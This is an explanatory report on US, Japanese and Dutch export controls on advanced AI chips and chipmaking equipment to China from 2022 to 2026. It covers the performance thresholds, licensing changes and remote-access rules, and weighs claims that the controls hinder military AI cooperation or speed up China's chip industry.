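# Export controls on advanced semiconductors to China and their effect on military AI cooperation

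## What are the chips, the controls and the cooperation in question?

Export controls are government rules that require sellers to get permission before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. In October 2022, the United States imposed broad controls on the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines used to make them, chiefly to slow the modernization of China's armed forces. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted their own companies' exports of some of these machines. Critics commonly argue that the policy also makes China and other US rivals less willing to cooperate on limiting the dangers of military AI, and pushes China to develop its own chip technology faster.

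### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply grids of numbers, called matrices, very fast. An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, and both training it (adjusting those numbers on example data) and running it consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion separate multiplications. None depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once, while an ordinary processor can do far fewer at a time. The amount of calculation available for this work is called compute.

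A processor's arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so manufacturers stack several memory chips and place the stack, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a typical product is made. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, controls the design and software. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, may fabricate the processor. SK Hynix or Samsung of South Korea, or Micron of the United States, supplies the memory. A step called advanced packaging joins the pieces, and contractors such as Hon Hai assemble the finished systems.

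TSMC depends in turn on machines from other countries. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, from ASML and the Japanese company Nikon, print coarser patterns.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each step using an index that sums the squares of suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

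| Step | Who holds it | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |

Most of these are market figures for 2025, though the share for Taiwan rests on a 2021 source and may have moved since.

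Entry is expensive, which helps explain why so few companies carry out each step. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, cites a price of $150 million for an EUV machine, which only a few chipmakers can afford. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) likewise describes a hardware business with a few very profitable firms and high barriers to entry. Production of less famous machines is also concentrated. In data from around 2021, Lin found that two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the tools that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals before printing, while American companies led in most of the tools that deposit thin films of material. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies as the five largest equipment makers that year. Washington therefore has a great deal of leverage over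 chip production, but other governments have some too.

Akimitsu also explains why losing a supplier is worse than paying more. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the input makes up 1% of the cost, doubling its price adds about 1%, which a manufacturer can absorb. Without the input, the manufacturer cannot make the product at all. China is itself a dominant supplier of gallium, a metal used in chips. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

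According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, China's toolmakers also gained market share between 2019 and 2024 in tools for etching, depositing and polishing, while lithography remained a critical constraint.

### Civilian and military uses

Chips perform the same matrix multiplications for civilian and military purposes. The use depends on the software and data, both of which the owner can change in an afternoon. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, is a recent example. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how image-recognition models in the system find possible targets in drone and satellite video, while a language model answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. That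 language model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, although the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms of use. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, pointed out that the same model will draft a marketing email or suggest a quick dinner. This American example offers little evidence of how far China's forces rely on the most advanced chips.

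The US government based its case for the controls on this overlap. The founding document, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export rules. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and design weapons, including nuclear ones. It also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defense industry, which makes it hard for sellers to know where a product will end up. A rule against military sales alone would therefore let some chips reach the military, so BIS chose to control exports of the most capable chips to all of China.

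Governments also control chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy, with chips, which are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer. Large clusters of chips are also easy to detect, their capacity is easy to measure, and few companies can make the chips.

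### How an export license works

An export license is a government's permission for a particular transaction. US rules can require one because of what the item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

Under an item-based control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a technical description, and anything that fits it needs a license for the listed destinations, whoever the buyer is. The October 2022 rule did this for chips above certain performance thresholds. An end-user control depends on the recipient. The best known is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organizations that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a license. Another end-user control covers advanced AI chips and applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS guidance (2026), it applies even when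 the company itself is located elsewhere, so exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, also need a license. End-use controls depend on the purpose. The 2022 rule required a license for items bound for supercomputers in China or for the production of advanced chips there.

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so these rules would have little force if they stopped at the US border. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from American technology, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need a US license even if it never enters the United States. The 2022 rule also required US citizens and companies to get a license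 before supporting advanced chip production in China, even where they could not determine the end use.

A license requirement can fall short of a ban, depending largely on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant must produce enough evidence to overturn it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particulars without that presumption. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most applications but allowed case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China that belonged to American or certain allied companies. Those reviews considered the level of technology, the customers and the plans for compliance. For some other goods, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations contain a general policy of approving exports to civilian users in China for civilian purposes.

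The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China in January 2026. Among other conditions, a company's sales to China may not exceed half the volume it has shipped to US customers, an American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen for unauthorized remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network by someone who could not lawfully buy them. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not almost certain. But the change granted no license by itself, so anyone looking for effects of the controls has to consider that trade may not have changed on the date the rule did.

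### A ladder of military AI cooperation

Military AI cooperation covers any joint step to limit the dangers of AI in armed forces. These steps vary widely in how much they require of a government, so it helps to rank them on that basis.

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of very advanced AI (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A declaration goes further because it publicly commits a government to a principle. In 2024, the two countries affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither had to show the other any proof that it was doing so.

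Lonergan defines confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to grow into a conflict. One example is the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026. Lonergan says the channel is not arms control because it would not restrain either side's AI or change the balance of power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

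The highest level of cooperation is verified limits, under which states accept a cap on what they build or do and let others check. For AI, these limits exist only as proposals, most of which concern advanced AI in general rather than weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a design in which inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled facility, members would by default refuse transfers to non-members, and any plant that inspectors could not track would stop production. Some of the technology for checking does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, meters inside a chip that count its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

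A country can consistently accept limited cooperation with a rival and refuse more demanding forms. Talking about nuclear accidents carries little risk for China and may help it avoid a catastrophe, whereas opening data centers to foreign inspectors would expose military secrets and might lock in an American lead. The same is true of the United States, which has its own secrets and programs. So a finding that China cooperates, or refuses to, means little unless it specifies the form of cooperation.

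### The two claims

The cooperation claim is that the controls make China and other rivals less willing to take such steps. It would gain support if Beijing had refused or broken off a step, linked that decision to the controls at the time, and returned to the step when the controls eased. It would lose support if comparable steps had continued or increased while the controls tightened, if the refusals dated from before October 2022, or if governments not subject to the controls had refused in the same way. Timing alone is weak evidence, because another dispute, such as one over arms sales to Taiwan, might explain a refusal just as well. Official statements are better evidence but still imperfect, because a government that wants the controls lifted has a reason to blame them for whatever goes wrong.

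The acceleration claim is that the controls speed up China's development of its own technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports this argument but notes that China was already seeking self-reliance. In 2014 its government adopted a plan to build a world-leading chip industry, across the whole supply chain, by 2030. New Chinese chips and factories after 2022 are therefore weak evidence on their own. Better evidence would be a break from the earlier trend, or a larger change among firms hit by the controls than among similar firms that were not (a difference-in-differences comparison). Evidence against the claim would include growth that continued at its old pace, or a rise in research spending and patents that never led to better chips.

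The effect of the controls also depends on what China would have achieved with free access to foreign tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. The agency notes that American sales before the controls helped China develop some of its capabilities. The controls may thus have given Chinese firms a stronger motive to innovate while taking away some of the means, and either effect could be larger.

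Either claim could be true without the other. Chinese chipmakers might advance quickly because they have lost their foreign suppliers, while diplomats continue talks about nuclear accidents because both governments still want to hold them. Or the controls might damage diplomacy while the chip industry makes little progress because it lacks EUV machines. Engineers, investors and industrial planners largely decide how the chip industry develops, while political and military leaders largely decide whether the two countries cooperate. Proving both claims would not settle whether the controls are worth having, because that also depends on how much they hold back China's armed forces.

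*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inspectors could monitor AI chip production because few companies carry out the key steps, though it concedes that China has an emerging supply chain. If export controls speed up that supply chain's growth, they may also make verified limits on AI, the most demanding form of cooperation, harder to police, regardless of how they affect Beijing's willingness to talk.

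## What do the US chip controls restrict, and how have they changed since 2022?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the US chip controls every year since it introduced them in October 2022. The early changes mostly closed gaps in the previous version. From 2025 the government also loosened some controls, and it made several important changes through letters and licensing decisions rather than published rules. The dates matter for both claims about side effects, because researchers can attribute a change in Chinese research or diplomacy to the controls only if the relevant restriction was already in force or people in China expected it.

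### October 2022: calculation speed and connection speed

The first restrictions came in letters that the US government sent to the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, limiting exports of certain chips (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Nvidia told investors at the time that officials wanted to address the risk of military use in China and Russia. BIS released its general rule on October 7, and the rule's chip controls took effect on October 21.

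Under that rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because companies split the training of large models across thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

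Nvidia's A100 chip met both thresholds, with a calculation score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers, which was just as fast at calculation but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the connections of its newer H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800, and both products were legal. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections did not prevent serious AI work.

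In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting supercomputers because they can improve data processing and analysis, including through AI. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet.

### October 2023: total processing performance

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It wrote that China sought to use such AI to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and repeated its 2022 concern about weapons design. The new rule removed connection speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It took effect on November 17, 2023, although Nvidia said the government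 had ordered it to comply for its main data-center chips from October 23.

The 2023 rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 1,600 (100 × 16). A typical AI chip runs about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same score at any precision. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

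BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced circuitry. Without it, a manufacturer could avoid the TPP limit by dividing a powerful processor into smaller ones. Dividing a chip with a TPP of 16,000 into four would give chips of 4,000 each, all below a limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each small chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would be the same as the original chip's.

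The resulting thresholds for data-center chips were these:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

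When a seller only had to give notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies had 25 days to object. Sellers could not use this notice process for military customers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming graphics processors, were exempt from these controls unless their total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or higher.

BIS also extended the chip controls, which in 2022 had applied to China and Macau, to several dozen other countries that Washington associated with security or missile risks or had placed under an arms embargo. The new rule required licenses for sales to these countries because a buyer there might pass chips on to China. Officials would normally approve sales to countries not under an arms embargo, unless the customer had a Chinese parent company.

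In comments to BIS on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress relayed a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Other commenters feared that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible. It also defended issuing the rule quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. Stockpiling makes the effects of the controls harder to study, because a new rule may not affect a company with large reserves until months or years later.

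### The H100, H20 and H200 against the thresholds

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It is from the same generation as the H100 and H200, and all three use a silicon die of about 814 square millimeters. The table applies the BIS formulas to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
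|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

Nvidia's data sheets for the H100 and H200 often list a figure about twice as high as the one BIS uses. The higher figure is for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, while BIS counts the figure without skipping.

The H100 has more than three times the TPP that triggers a license. The H20 narrowly avoids every row of the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points (1.3%) below 2,400. Because its TPP exceeds 1,600, its density also matters, but at 2.9 it is below the 3.2 that would have required advance notice. Nvidia reached these figures by selling a large chip with about 15% of an H100's computing performance, which lowers both TPP and density. Making a slow chip this way is expensive and hard to explain except as a response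 to the thresholds.

The H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100, meaning it can read data from its memory faster. This matters a great deal for running a language model, because the processor typically has to read a large share of the model's stored numbers from memory to produce each new word, and it often has to wait for them. Training depends more on raw calculation. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for an H100 in training but useful for running finished models, and the 2023 thresholds did not measure memory bandwidth.

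### December 2024: memory and more toolmakers

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment, and some of the software keys that unlock design and production tools. Until then, a Chinese company could design its own AI processor and buy the memory separately from a South Korean supplier. The memory threshold covered every high-bandwidth memory stack then in production, and the foreign direct product rule extended the controls to stacks made outside the United States.

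Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules' stated goal as impairing China's ability to make the advanced chips used in AI. BIS justified this partly by citing the chips' military uses. A companion rule added 140 organizations to the Entity List, all involved in developing or producing advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands had their own controls on chipmaking tools by then, and BIS exempted some exports from countries with comparable rules.

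The memory control applied only to memory sold as a separate part, so Nvidia could still ship the H20 to China with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory attached. Chinese chip designers lost access to a key component that Chinese data centers could still import inside finished American chips. This matters for the acceleration claim because it gave Chinese firms that build chips more reason than firms that only use them to find a domestic memory supplier.

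### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to require licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS said the measures were necessary for national security. In practice, they were meant to stop chips from reaching China through countries where the 2023 rule had not required licenses.

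The AI Diffusion Framework had three tiers. Close allies could buy with few limits, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most other countries received a quota. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with Washington. Dividing 790 million by 50,000 gives a TPP of 15,800 per chip, almost exactly that of an H100.

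The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The rule's main requirements were due to apply from May 15, so companies never had to comply with them. The same day as the announcement, BIS issued three pieces of guidance, on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, the warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, and the legal risk of dealing in China's own advanced chips, some of which BIS believed had been produced in breach of US rules. The guidance did not restore a license requirement for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, so companies there without a Chinese parent could again expect to import large numbers of Nvidia chips without a license.

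A separate rule from January 2025, still in effect, requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor ordered by an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from Taiwan through an intermediary that misstates their purpose.

### The H20 license demand and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China without changing the published thresholds. According to Nvidia's statement to investors, officials told the company on April 9 that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

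The license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip addressed the weakness in the 2023 thresholds, but the government applied it strictly for only about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. Officials began issuing them in August, and President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. The H20 still needed a license, but the requirement now had little practical effect. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

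A timeline of the controls based only on published rules would miss both changes. This is a problem for studies of Chinese companies, because the H20 was the most capable Nvidia AI chip they could lawfully buy at the time, and losing it may have affected them more than some of the formal rules did.

### January 2026: the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. BIS put this into practice on January 15, 2026, by publishing a policy of case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, and so is the H100, which officials had treated as too dangerous to sell to China since 2022.

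The Bureau of Industry and Security also named AMD's MI325X as an eligible chip. By AMD's specifications, it has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next generation of chips is well over the limits. The B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. License applications for chips above the limits still face a presumption of denial.

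BIS justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, and it attached conditions meant to keep the chips from China's armed forces. An exporter must confirm that no military or intelligence user will receive the chips or use them remotely. It must also list any remote customers from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A Chinese cloud company that hosts the chips needs permission from BIS before it gives undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips.

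These conditions fit poorly with BIS's 2022 argument about military-civil fusion, because they depend on exporters and Chinese buyers being able to tell civilian users from military ones. Once the chips are in a Chinese data center, BIS can do little to check what they compute.

The cap limits a company's sales of each product to China to half of what it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could seek licenses to sell 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times the quota that the diffusion framework would have given a middle-tier country.

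The new policy also covers only direct exports from the United States. A seller still faces a presumption of denial if it wants to ship an H200 from Taiwan straight to China or supply a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. A Chinese company might therefore get a license for chips in Shenzhen but not for the same chips abroad.

### May 2026: Chinese-owned companies abroad

The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China dates from November 2023, but for about a year it was unclear whether it still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) trace the confusion to the diffusion framework, which had moved the requirement from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

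BIS said on May 31, 2026, that the license requirement had remained in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes it as clarifying an existing duty. The guidance was therefore not a new restriction, though some sellers may have become more careful afterwards.

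In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List and some similar controls to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension is due to end on November 9, 2026, and does not affect the separate, narrower ownership rule for AI chips.

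### November 2026: rented chips

Even a strict ban on chip sales to Chinese companies left them free to rent access to the chips. A company in Singapore could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and sell computing time over the internet to a customer in Beijing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a BIS opinion of January 2009. BIS had concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, since no controlled item changed hands, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014.

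Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, drew attention to the gap in 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Renting to Chinese customers was generally lawful at the time, but diverting the chips would have broken existing rules.

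The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites the risk that rented computing power could help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyberattacks and disinformation. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

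The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which equals about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train a leading Chinese model in 2024 would have about 2.7 times that TPP, since H800s have the same TPP as H100s.

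An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one system among several buildings, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. But it seems to let a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips could not easily exchange results, but it could work well for running many copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity.

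The license requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center imports them for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports. BIS will accept public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

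BIS exempted recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social media companies because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. It will review license applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips abroad.

The rule also formally repeals the diffusion framework and the control on model weights, and partly replaces the framework. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies can still import chips for their own data centers in these countries without a license if the exporter reports the sales. BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The agency also made it harder for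 chip designers in countries subject to the license requirement to convince a factory that an advanced processor is not a controlled AI chip.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

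Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department, which houses BIS, was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that the investigation had begun in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Trump's remark is weak evidence about one company, but it raises a problem for the claim that the controls affect China's willingness to cooperate. If officials delay restrictions when relations with Beijing are good, calm diplomacy and loose controls will tend to occur together even if the controls have no such effect.

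### What Congress is weighing

Most of these changes came from the executive branch, which can reverse them quickly. Several bills would limit its ability to do so, including one from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would make control over remote access part of the law. The House of Representatives has passed it. The November rule already covers much of what the bill would, but a statute would stay in force if the executive branch changed its policy. It would also give BIS a stronger response to anyone who cited its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

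Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, which could slow or block exports of the H200. Another proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. Lawmakers also want to compel allies to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers through the proposed MATCH Act. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, identified that bill as a continuing source of tension with the Dutch government, even as the Netherlands joined a US-led alliance on chip supply in June 2026.

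In early December 2026, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass measures that might not get a vote on their own. If the final bill gave Congress a say over export licenses, a president could not promise Beijing easier access to chips as confidently.

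## What have Japan and the Netherlands restricted, and why did they join?

The United States can stop American companies from selling chipmaking tools to China, but the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. Japanese companies make tools for etching, cleaning and depositing layers. Tokyo Electron and Screen dominate coating tools, and Canon and Nikon make lithography machines that compete with ASML's less advanced models. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* recounts that after the October 2022 rule, a US official told Reuters that US controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

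Japan and the Netherlands introduced license requirements in 2023. Their rules are narrower than the American ones, and by late 2026 the differences had led to an open dispute between the American and Dutch governments.

### How older machines print fine patterns

The Netherlands has kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. The dispute is over the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because factories can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes.

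A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory controls the process, and for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light and keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, they reach a half-pitch of 40 nanometers (0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35). An EUV machine with 13.5-nanometer light and a numerical aperture of 0.33 would reach about 11 nanometers at the same k.

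A factory can get past the DUV limit by printing every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another. Two exposures bring the half-pitch down to about 20 nanometers, and four to about 10. The factory can also print once, deposit a thin film on both sides of each line, and etch the line away, leaving two lines in place of one. This method needs fewer exposures but relies heavily on deposition and etching tools, so export controls on those tools matter too. TSMC made its first "7-nanometer" chips (the name of a generation, not a measurement) with immersion machines in 2018. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC did the same for a Huawei phone in 2023.

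Every extra pass takes time and ruins some chips. Suppose each pass leaves 98% of the chips intact and a design has ten fine layers. Then 82% of the chips survive with one pass per layer (0.98 to the 10th power), but only 45% survive with four (0.98 to the 40th power). Chipmakers keep their real figures secret, but losses compound in the same way. The passes must also line up to within a nanometer or two. Both the US and Dutch rules use a machine's alignment accuracy, called overlay, to decide which immersion machines need a license.

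Immersion machines therefore give China a slow and wasteful way to make chips that would be cheaper to make with EUV. China has already imported hundreds of these machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter controls.

### The 2023 rules and their extensions

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They did not publish it, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports and the rules that followed.

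The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the controls in a letter to parliament on March 8, 2023. She wrote that they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military deployment and weapons of mass destruction, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The government published the regulation in June, and it took effect on September 1. Exporters then needed a license to send certain deposition tools and ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i model onward, outside the European Union.

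Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced its own list on March 31, and the controls began on July 23. The list covers 23 types of equipment: eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Exporters can use simpler licenses for 42 countries and regions. Sales anywhere else, including China, need individual approval.

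Neither government named China as its target, and Japan's trade minister said he had no particular country in mind. This followed the convention for export controls outside the United States. Most allied systems grew out of agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. Under its founding document, the arrangement will not be directed against any state. Adding an item to its list requires every member to agree, including Russia, and CSIS estimates that this can take up to three years. Japan and the Netherlands acted on their own authority because they could not use that process.

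The Netherlands has since extended its rules twice. In September 2024 it added two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States had claimed control over exports of these machines to some Chinese factories in late 2023, so the main effect was that ASML applied for a license from the Dutch government instead of the American one. In April 2025 the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment. Japan added a few technologies in 2024, including some electron microscopes used to examine chips.

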